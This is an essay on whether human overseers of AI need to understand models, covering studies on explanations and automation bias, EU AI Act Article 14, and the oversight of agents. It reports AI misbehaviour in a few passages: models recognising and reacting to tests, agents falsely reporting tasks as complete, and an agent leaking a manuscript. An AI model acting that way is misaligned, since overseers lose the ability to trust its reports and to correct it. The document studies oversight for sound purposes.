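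In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model and revised their estimates afterwards, and the gap disappeared. In the fourth, about half of the 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who didn't see the warning, people who saw the formula did worse again. People who saw the warning corrected the model more, and seeing the formula made no significant difference to them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula had overloaded people with information, so they looked at the numbers and missed what was odd about the apartment.

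### Explanations and team accuracy

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a weakness in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. In those studies, the AI alone did better than people working with it. For example, when the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people working with the AI 75%. In such a task, anything that persuades people to agree with the AI will look like a benefit.

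Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 online workers. In two of the tasks, people judged whether reviews were positive, with beer reviews in one and book reviews in the other. In the third, they answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that LIME identified as influential.

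On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation reached 88%. Explanations made no significant overall difference on this task or the other two, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, which raised accuracy when the advice was right and often lowered it when the advice was wrong. On book reviews, however, explaining the AI's choice improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy to see and people learned to rely on it less.

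The same thing could happen at the bank. Suppose the scorer is right about 80 of 100 applications. Without explanations, an employee accepts 72 of the 80 correct verdicts and overrides 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so 82 decisions are right. With explanations, the employee accepts 76 correct verdicts but overrides only 7 wrong ones, so 83 decisions are right. The bank's decisions would be slightly more accurate, even though the employee catches fewer of the scorer's errors.

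### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation had no significant effect on either result.

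It mattered much more who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the stronger of the two. When the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One research team used the same set-up for several tasks and found both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
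| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a credit officer who knows lending well may catch more of the scorer's errors than one who has only studied an explanation of the scorer.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, is an automated meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI. Its October 2026 results cover 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and are similar to the earlier ones. People working with AI showed a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of people alone or AI alone. This time, however, studies in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people alone.

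This result makes it less certain that explanations make no difference, but it is weak evidence that they improve oversight. The researchers describe the comparison as exploratory and didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made. The studies with explanations may also differ in other ways from those without. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by people. Even if the result holds, people can do better than they would alone by agreeing more often with an AI that outperforms them, without catching any more of its errors.

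### Studies with clinicians

Most participants in the earlier experiments on explanations were online workers, who may have little in common with a trained overseer. Xuhai Xu and colleagues tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the lay people judged whether moles were cancerous, while the physicians listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions.

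The lay people became more accurate with AI, largely because they deferred to it. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, they trusted a language model's explanations whether right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians in the same way. But Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view, especially if a language model explained it. This fits the apartment experiment in which people made their own estimates first.

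Other studies found that expertise gave less protection. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites one in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. That figure combines the effects of the bad advice and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations themselves did harm.

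Other evidence is more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, covers 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions. Diagnostic performance improved in 23 of them and didn't change significantly in four. In one study, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when clinicians saw explanations based on examples. In another it rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but the explanations were part of broader AI assistance, so the AI's diagnosis may account for much of the gain. Some of the studies measured how often clinicians agreed with the AI, but more agreement is an improvement only when the AI is right.

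The kind of explanation and the clinician's experience also seem to matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study in which radiologists did better with local explanations based on features of the image than with global ones based on typical examples. It describes another in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. Less experienced people may gain more because they defer more to the AI, in which case they would also lose more when it is wrong.

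### Explanations from language models

So far, language models' prose explanations don't seem to have made people better overseers, even though they are easier to read than highlighted words or a formula. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations did not meaningfully improve average accuracy. People relied on the AI more, and their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on right ones. Persuasive explanations also made them slower.

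*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a somewhat better result. It measured appropriate reliance, meaning following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Explanations raised this by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined verdict, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

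People also struggle to find flaws in a model's written reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read reasoning that contained deliberate errors. Their trust in it depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and those who agreed and trusted it more detected fewer errors. Participants were particularly bad at noticing missing steps. A bank employee who already thinks an applicant should be refused may therefore be the least likely to notice a gap in the five lines of the loan trace.

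### Why people accept bad advice

Information overload explains the apartment results fairly well, but not why vague explanations convinced lay people. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence. It cites evidence that an explanation can create trust even if its content is random. A chain of thought may be especially convincing because it resembles how a careful person works through a problem. Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. This seems too strong, since the reasons can also contain a mistake that users can spot, but it is a fair warning about using explanations to reassure people.

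Automation bias can mislead experts who have seen a system perform well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. This is how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

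| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the errors. The suggestions were simulated, so the percentages may differ in hospitals. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found a smaller gap among clinicians who used an AI tool to diagnose autism. They were right in 62.5% of cases when the tool was right and in 40.0% when it was wrong, and their confidence did not follow the tool's accuracy.

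Too little time per case probably makes this worse. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports concern that clinicians under time pressure or with heavy workloads will rely too much on black-box systems. This is plausible, but none of the experiments above varied the time available. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people spent about 17 seconds on a review and a minute on a logic question, and explanations brought no significant gain on either task. More time might help only if people spend it checking the case. The slower decisions in the experiment on persuasive explanations were no more accurate.

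### How many explanation methods have researchers tested on people?

Very few papers on explainable AI seem to include a test with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on the subject with a librarian's help. Only 253 had titles or abstracts containing terms for tests with people, such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The researchers read these papers and judged 237 to be on topic. Of those, 128 included a study with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254 papers found.

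The true share is probably higher, because the published search terms do not include the common phrase "user study". The search would probably have missed Bansal and colleagues' experiment, whose abstract uses "user studies", and the one on apartment prices, whose abstract mentions "participants". Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which only about one in five included an evaluation with users.

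Some of the tests were also poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many researchers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was clearly worse. A bank couldn't tell from such a test whether an explanation tool would help its employees catch errors.

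### Do oversight rules assume too much of people?

In 2022, the researcher Ben Green criticised policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He wrote that these policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can do this effectively (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). He argued that the policies can fail and can also do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and then avoid responsibility by pointing to the person overseeing it. A bank could similarly defend a bad credit-scoring system by saying that an employee signs every decision letter.

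The experiments support much of this criticism, especially for lay people and for tasks the AI does better than people. But the assumption sometimes holds. People who were better than the AI at identifying birds did better still with its help, and the physicians in the skin study resisted wrong advice fairly well. Performance also depends on how the task is set up. People caught more of the apartment model's mistakes when they saw a warning, and those who had seen the formula were no longer at a disadvantage when they made their own estimates first.

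The evidence is also mostly about one kind of overseer. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, like the bank employee who signs each letter. The experiments hardly tested the task of an employee who watches a dashboard for patterns across hundreds of decisions.

Another reply to Green is that a law can make effective oversight a requirement. The EU AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively, and it mentions automation bias. On a strict reading, a system breaks this rule if its overseers cannot catch its errors. But this answers Green only if somebody checks whether overseers can catch them.

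Wilson and colleagues go further and infer from the meta-analysis that better models may lead to worse outcomes. This doesn't follow, because the loss was relative to the AI working alone. When the AI was the stronger of the two, people with its help did 0.74 standard deviations better than people without it.

### Poor explanations or no use for understanding?

The experiments give good reason to think that current explanations often fail to help people catch errors. They offer less support for the much stronger claim that *understanding* a system doesn't help, because many of the explanations could not have taught anyone much about the model. For the logic questions, for example, one of the researchers adapted or wrote short arguments for the possible answers without looking at how the model had reached its choice. Someone could fully understand such an argument without learning where the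 model tends to go wrong.

The apartment experiments come closest to testing understanding, because the researchers checked whether people could predict the model's output. People who saw the two-feature formula predicted it best, but seeing the formula did not help them correct the model's mistakes. Even with a warning about the unusual apartment, they did no better than people with a black box. This is evidence against the idea that knowing how a model works is enough to oversee it.

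But the participants were lay people who had practised on no more than ten apartments, and nobody had taught them what the formula got wrong. A better experiment, unlike any described here, would train one group until they could say where a model fails, train another only in the subject matter, and compare how many errors each group caught.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this weakness to design a case it would get wrong. They say the weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. Knowing the formula therefore helped the researchers find a failure in advance, even though it did not help participants while they were estimating prices.

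## Can oversight be adequate without understanding the internals?

The apartment experiments suggest having specialists study the model and overseers use the specialists' findings. Some philosophers go further and argue that nobody needs to know how a system computes its outputs if there is good evidence that the outputs are usually right.

### Relying on a track record

Durán and Formanek argue in *Grounds for trust* (2019) that a scientist can be justified in believing a computer simulation's result without being able to follow its steps, as long as the simulation is reliable. They start from process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. On this basis, people can trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works.

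Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability. Scientists can check the program against its equations and against real-world data, test whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, look at the record of earlier simulations, and consult experts. The bank could do much the same with its loan scorer without knowing what a hidden unit does. It could compare scores with repayments, make small changes to applicants' data, look at how similar scorers have done elsewhere, and ask experienced credit officers.

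Scientists already work this way. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, points out that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which rely on random sampling, even though nobody could follow them in practice. He suggests treating opacity as a trade-off between a result's benefit and the effort of inspecting the process behind it.

One process can have several track records, which is a well-known difficulty for reliabilism. The philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman called this the generality problem in 1998. Suppose that in a test the scorer judges 9,500 of 10,000 applicants correctly, but only 120 of the 200 who are self-employed. For a self-employed applicant, the scorer is 95% reliable if the bank counts everyone and 60% reliable if it counts only the self-employed. The second figure is clearly the better guide, but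 the bank has to know that self-employment matters before it can calculate that figure. Someone who understood the model might suspect this in advance.

Knowing that the scorer is reliable also does little to help an overseer find its errors. If it is right 95% of the time, an employee who knows nothing else has the same reason to accept every verdict, including the 5% that are wrong, and would never override one. To find the errors, the employee needs information that separates suspicious cases from ordinary ones. This could be a fact in the applicant's file, such as a debt with an extra zero, rather than anything about the network. A track record can therefore justify the bank in using the scorer without enabling anyone to oversee it.

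### Medicines that work by unknown mechanisms

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that clinicians should care more about whether good evidence supports a system's accuracy than about whether they can explain how the system works. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is uncertain.

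His examples also cast doubt on the common claim that the lack of understanding of AI is new, since aspirin is at least a partial precedent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", a remark quoted in SUFE's *Can We Break Open AI’s Black Box?*.

Trusting a plausible mechanism can even be dangerous. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths. In the trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

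The comparison with drugs works best for a system that does one fixed task and never changes. The bank could randomly assign applications to the scorer or to credit officers and compare the losses. To find out whether the scorer rejects the right people, the bank would also have to lend to a random sample of those rejected, because otherwise it can't learn whether they would have repaid. Few banks will want to do this, but the results would be far better evidence than an explanation that sounds sensible.

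The comparison with drugs is weaker in other ways. A drug's composition stays the same from year to year, whereas a provider can update a model overnight, and the old trial may then provide little evidence about the new version. A drug also has a limited list of approved uses. London himself wants to restrict machine learning systems to specific tasks for which someone has validated their accuracy. The loan scorer could meet this condition, but the condition would rule out most uses of a general-purpose language model.

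Doctors still cared how treatments worked. In 1971, John Vane showed that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins. Some prostaglandins protect the stomach lining, so the discovery also helped explain why aspirin can cause stomach bleeding. Trials can show that a treatment works in the patients they cover, and knowing its mechanism helps people guess when it might harm other patients.

### What people want interpretability for

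Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people rarely want interpretability for its own sake. They want to justify decisions, prevent discrimination, or settle disagreements between a person and a machine, and she thinks they can often do this without interpretability. To check for discrimination, for example, the bank can compare how the scorer treats otherwise similar applicants from different groups. This could reveal unfair treatment even if every hidden unit had a harmless-looking description.

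This is a useful test for any demand to open up a model, because whoever makes the demand must say what they would do with the result. Her argument is harder to apply when a person disagrees with the model. Suppose the scorer refuses an applicant and the bank employee knows that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month. The employee should give the new job extra weight if the file lists the old salary, but doing so would count the job twice if the file already lists the new one.

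The employee therefore has to know what information the scorer has already used. In this case, a list of its inputs, with the date of each figure, would be enough. Many cases that seem to require understanding a model's internals require understanding its data instead.

### Human experts are opaque too

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that it is a double standard to demand much more transparency from machines than from people. A credit officer can give a reason for rejecting an applicant, such as a large debt, but can't describe what happened in their brain, and the reason may be a rationalisation. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of automated decisions should generally give reasons too, rather than describe the system's internals.

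They are right about what an applicant can reasonably demand. A refusal letter written by a person doesn't describe that person's brain, and a list of an AI system's activations would be no more useful to the applicant. But this doesn't mean the bank has equally good grounds for trusting the person and the AI system.

People can predict a credit officer's behaviour partly because they share a background with the officer. An officer who has learned to read accounts won't start approving every applicant whose surname contains a "q", but a network might learn something equally strange if its training data encouraged it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) contrasts delegating to people with delegating to AI agents. Managers teach subordinates what matters through training, workplace habits and conversation, and if a subordinate misunderstands, the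 manager can ask whether they see why a task matters. The paper argues that none of these channels is reliably available with an AI agent, and in particular that a conversation may not change the agent's underlying dispositions.

An overseer can ask a language model questions. Warwick Business School suggests using human interaction as a template for questioning AI more effectively, instead of trying to open the black box. But a model can describe carrying the 1 in a sum when it used a different method, so its explanation is weaker evidence than a colleague's would usually be.

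The bank can test the scorer more easily than a credit officer in one respect, because it can run the same file through the scorer a hundred times and change one detail each time, whereas an officer would get tired and remember the file. But if 50 officers each handle 200 of the bank's 10,000 applications, one officer's prejudice can affect only 200 applicants, while a similar fault in the scorer can affect any of the 10,000. That is a good reason to investigate the scorer more thoroughly than any single officer, so some double standard seems justified.

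### Why not use a model people can read?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin rejects the assumption behind the arguments so far that the bank must choose between an opaque model and a worse one. She finds that interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as income and debt. She reasons that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

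Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. It may draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. Rudin describes a model with similar accuracy that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of these conditions:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
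- The person has more than three prior offences.

Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. A defendant can check that the court has his age and record right, and a lawyer can object that the first rule treats men and women differently. Both are much harder with COMPAS. Rudin also reports that typing errors in the inputs to COMPAS have affected decisions about people's freedom.

Rudin doesn't think explaining a black box afterwards is an adequate substitute for understanding it. If the explanation matched the original model perfectly, a court could use the explanation and discard the original. If the match is imperfect, the explanation is sometimes wrong, and a defendant may not know when.

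This argument is strong in the bank's case, because the bank can train a points system on the same records as the network and compare the two. If they predict repayment equally well, it is hard to see a reason to accept the network's opacity. The argument doesn't prove that every opaque model is unacceptable. If a network would prevent many more deaths than the best readable model, a hospital that refused to use it would also have to justify that decision.

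It is also weak where no readable alternative exists. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can summarise a medical record or answer a customer's email as well as a language model. The statistician Bryon Aragam, quoted in the same article as Amodei, thinks developers can build a network of any size with interpretability "baked in from the beginning". So far, the weight-sparse transformers show this only on a small scale.

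### When past reliability doesn't carry over

Where there is no readable alternative, the case for oversight without insight depends mostly on testing. Suppose a provider tests a model on 3,000 cases and finds no serious failure. If each case has the same unknown chance $p$ of a failure, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{3000}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

The provider can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If the model then handles a million cases, it could still have up to 1,000 serious failures. The calculation assumes that the million cases resemble the 3,000 test cases.

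An AI system's success with one group of customers may not predict how it will deal with another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to have its model Claude run a small vending machine business. In the first attempt, Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. Anthropic improved the system, and a later version did much better in the company's offices. But when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Still, the owner needed only the accounts to discover these failures, and didn't need to understand Claude's activations.

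Testing provides weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can set lower limits on a model's abilities but not upper ones. A model that breaks into a computer during a test can do so, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or more attempts.

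A system can also behave differently because someone is testing it. In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Because the cars passed reliably in the laboratory, more laboratory tests would only have strengthened the false conclusion that they met the limits. Researchers had uncovered the discrepancy without reading the software, by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board.

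In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser and colleagues (2026) see a similar danger for AI. They argue that tests of AI models aren't independent of the models, because the same competitive pressures and institutional incentives shape both. A model may therefore behave differently in use than in tests. In September 2026, Osborne and Barez wrote in *Flying blind into the AI age* that better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI were urgently needed.

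Road tests exposed Volkswagen's cheating on laboratory emissions tests, and overseers can similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. This works less well for rare and serious harms, such as cyberattacks, because the harm would have to occur before overseers could make the comparison. It is also hard to know whether any test is realistic enough if the model can pick up on subtle cues that it is being tested.

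Looking inside the model can help here. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising tests, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. The researchers' understanding of these patterns was far from complete, but it gave them evidence that ordinary tests couldn't. This is the best argument for insight into internals, but it supports having specialists run such experiments before release much more than it supports expecting a bank employee to know about activations.

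### What an effective overseer needs

Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). Overseers need enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Understanding the model would not fix a lack of causal power, self-control or the right intentions. For example, a bank employee without permission to reverse a refusal lacks causal power. An employee may also lack self-control when exhausted after eight hours at the dashboard, or the right intentions if their bonus depends on speed.

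The knowledge condition concerns the whole situation. To decide whether to intervene, the employee has to notice that something may be wrong, know what they can do about it, and have some idea of the consequences. Reversing a refusal is easy, but stopping the scorer might leave thousands of applicants waiting.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, try to say how little understanding is too little. They propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", below which a person may still approve decisions but can no longer govern them. To stay above it, an overseer must be able to do three things:

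- **Verify** an output by looking for contradictions and unsupported steps.
- **Reconstruct** the reasoning when the system fails.
- **Recognise** when a case goes beyond what the system should handle, and pass it on.

The second requirement seems to conflict with the paper's abstract, according to which the threshold "does not require full reasoning reconstruction". The conflict mostly disappears if the overseer has to reconstruct the reasoning that the *task* needs, not the model's computation. The bank employee should be able to compare the debt and income in the applicant's file, look up the guideline and reach a defensible decision. Lin and colleagues' examples support this reading, since they want doctors to be able to draw up a list of possible diagnoses and software developers to reason about how a program can fail.

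Even on this reading, the requirement excludes anyone who oversees a system that does something they couldn't do themselves, which sometimes seems too strict. Schliesser discusses a remark by the mathematician Terence Tao about AI systems that reach a proof as if by helicopter, without the journey that teaches mathematicians about the landscape. A mathematician might check every line of such a proof and be sure it is correct, even if they couldn't have found it themselves. Here verification seems to make up for a lack of reconstruction, although Lin and colleagues say that strength in one capacity can't make up for weakness in another. The requirement makes more sense at the bank, because lending decisions don't come with proofs.

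Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding drops below the threshold, because a working system hides the loss until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but they do not measure where the threshold lies for any job.

### Knowing on someone else's behalf

An overseer doesn't have to know everything personally. Baum, Kiener and colleagues build on the philosophical tradition of "meaningful human control", in which at least one person in the chain of design or use must understand the system's capabilities and be in a suitable position to take responsibility for it. That person could be an engineer at the firm that sold the scorer.

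The odd scores of richer customers show how such sharing might work. An engineer finds the cause, and the provider puts a warning in the manual. The bank can then instruct its employees not to set interest rates by the score, and the dashboard software can flag any attempt to do so. The employees benefit from the engineer's knowledge without having to understand it.

For oversight to work, knowledge about the system has to reach someone with the power to act in time for them to use it. A warning on page 212 of a manual doesn't help an employee who has 30 seconds to decide. If only the engineer can spot a fault and only the employee can stop the system, the institution meets two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, but neither person meets both. An alarm or a telephone line between them might fix this for a slow loan decision, but not for a system that acts within milliseconds.

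Some knowledge is also hard to delegate. No list of warnings covers every case, so the employee has to judge whether a case resembles any on the list and be willing to ask for help. An institution can support this by checking what its staff can still do alone. Eye News reports that doctors and aviation safety experts recommend that hospitals assess clinicians without AI and require a minimum amount of unaided practice, much as pilots have to keep up their manual flying. Lin and colleagues recommend similar drills. They also want teams to keep recording the reasons for decisions, since a team that defers entirely to AI outputs loses the shared knowledge it would need to dispute one.

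Teams can't share an explanation that none of them has. The loan scorer's engineer can trace every weight, but no one at a company that makes a large language model can do the same. The provider's tests, partial traces and experience with other customers may still be useful to the deployer.

When an institution can't keep its overseers above the threshold, Lin and colleagues say it should redesign the system, change the person's role, or give the responsibility to a team that can handle it. They object to blaming individuals for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

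### Overseeing agents

Oversight gets harder when an agent takes thousands of actions by itself. Baum, Kiener and colleagues use the example of an agent that handles a professor's correspondence. If it deals with 40 messages an hour, it gets through 1,600 in a 40-hour week. Reviewing each one for a minute would take the professor about 27 hours, so she might save little time by delegating the work.

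Checking individual actions could also miss the problem. Each time the agent declines a meeting, it may have a good reason, such as a full calendar. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent might decline 30 of 50 requests from students and only 20 of 100 from everyone else. The professor, who cares about supervising her students, would object to this pattern if she saw it. She needs a count of the agent's decisions and an idea of what she wanted to see it, but she doesn't need to know how the agent works internally.

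Baum and colleagues therefore want overseers to do much of their work in advance. The professor writes down the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she inspects the results and revises these instructions. Much of what she has to understand is then her own commitments rather than the machine. She still has to know which kinds of instruction the agent follows reliably, which is knowledge of its capacities and limitations in the sense of Article 14.

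The inspection needs trustworthy records. Baum and colleagues say the system must keep a readable record of enough of its reasoning for someone to compare its conduct with the instructions. Since written reasoning can be incomplete, it would be safer to rely mainly on records of what the agent did. They cite tests in which agents reported that a task was complete when the state of the computer showed that it wasn't. A log made by separate software would have shown that the task was unfinished.

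Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the AI Act is suited to AI agents. They write that Article 14(4) "(naively)" assumes that overseers can make sense of an agent's behaviour in real time, and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has anticipated what should trigger it. Undoing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to, which no longer exists once an agent has, for example, sent a confidential manuscript to a journalist. They add that developers who build on another company's model may not receive enough information about it to meet their own duties.

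The criticism identifies real weaknesses but depends on a rather strict reading of Article 14, which calls for appropriate and proportionate measures and doesn't say that an overseer must follow each action as it happens. A person can press a stop button without having predicted why it would be needed. Baum and colleagues read the duty to detect "unexpected performance" as covering patterns across many actions, which an overseer could find by regular inspection. On that reading, the article can apply to agents, although inspecting actions afterward is too late for the manuscript. Irreversible actions need a limit set in advance, such as a rule that the agent can't send attachments to new contacts without approval.

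Baum and colleagues also hold the professor answerable for harm within her role even if she did nothing wrong. A student whom the agent has shut out can demand an answer from her even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent reached its decision. This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' view that responsibility should depend on a person's ability to verify and intervene, because being answerable here means having to account for the harm, and the professor can escape blame if she has a good excuse. "Nobody could have understood the agent" might not be a good excuse, though, if she knew that when she switched it on.

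They admit that written instructions and inspection schedules can end up satisfying a regulator without controlling anything. They conclude that a high-risk agent should not be deployed until people can inspect and correct it adequately, but leave open whether using it sooner would break Article 14, which would have to be settled case by case.

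## How could a standard short of full understanding be written and tested?

A rule against using a high-risk agent until people can adequately inspect and correct it only works if someone can test whether they are able to. The words "properly understand" in Article 14 raise the same difficulty, because inspectors can't observe understanding directly. But they can give overseers tasks that would be hard to do without understanding the system, and count the mistakes.

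### Five abilities an inspector could check

Suppose a company uses a screener, a program that scores job applications and rejects those below a cut-off. The Act counts this use as high-risk too. An employee in the personnel department oversees the screener, and the manual warns that it treats parental leave as unemployment. For this employee, proper understanding could consist of five abilities:

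| Ability | A task that tests it |
|---|---|
| State what the system is for and when it fails | Without the manual, sort ten proposed uses into allowed and forbidden, and name the known weaknesses |
| Predict where it will err | Pick the applications it will probably misjudge, before seeing any scores |
| Recognise an anomaly | Find wrong results among right ones |
| Interpret an output and its uncertainty | Explain what a score of 0.72 means and how far off it could be |
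| Know when to stop the system | Watch a simulated week in which something goes wrong, and decide when to halt |

This list is an interpretation of Article 14, which doesn't prescribe any tests. It would suit "comprehensive" understanding equally well.

None of the tasks mentions weights or hidden units, but knowing about them might help. An employee who has learned that the screener counts months without an employer could work out that it will misjudge parents. Another employee could get equally good at predicting its mistakes by seeing hundreds of them. The company could test both employees and teach its staff about the mechanism if that knowledge helped.

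One test can't replace all five. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the model's formula were the best at predicting its price estimates but no better than others at correcting its mistakes.

### What official texts ask for

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 14 whose wording is stricter than the Act's. It says the people responsible for a system must be able to "understand in detail" its capabilities and limitations, and the information the system gives should ensure its "complete understanding" by everyone who deals with it. Spain's government had asked for "adequately" in 2021, but the Spanish guide now uses wording close to "fully". The guide doesn't explain how to check for complete understanding.

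The best idea in AESIA's guidance is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. For example, an insulin pump's software proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor must mark it as wrong and give the correct one. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it in tests before release and in training. AESIA recommends the mode to counter automation bias, but it also tests understanding, because a doctor who doesn't know what the pump gets wrong is less likely to catch the error.

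The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, calls oversight "effective" in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. It says overseers need the information "to understand and evaluate the system's decisions", and systems should provide confidence scores and a clear rationale. The EDPS doesn't offer this as a legal interpretation, and it warns that explanations may not reveal when a case is beyond a system's capabilities. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants and were less accurate when they saw wrong recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations.

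California's rules on automated decision-making technology come close to a list of abilities. A human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the tool's output, review and analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer meets these requirements, the tool doesn't count as automated decision-making technology under the rules, and the business avoids the duties attached to it. Businesses that already use the technology for hiring, lending and other major decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

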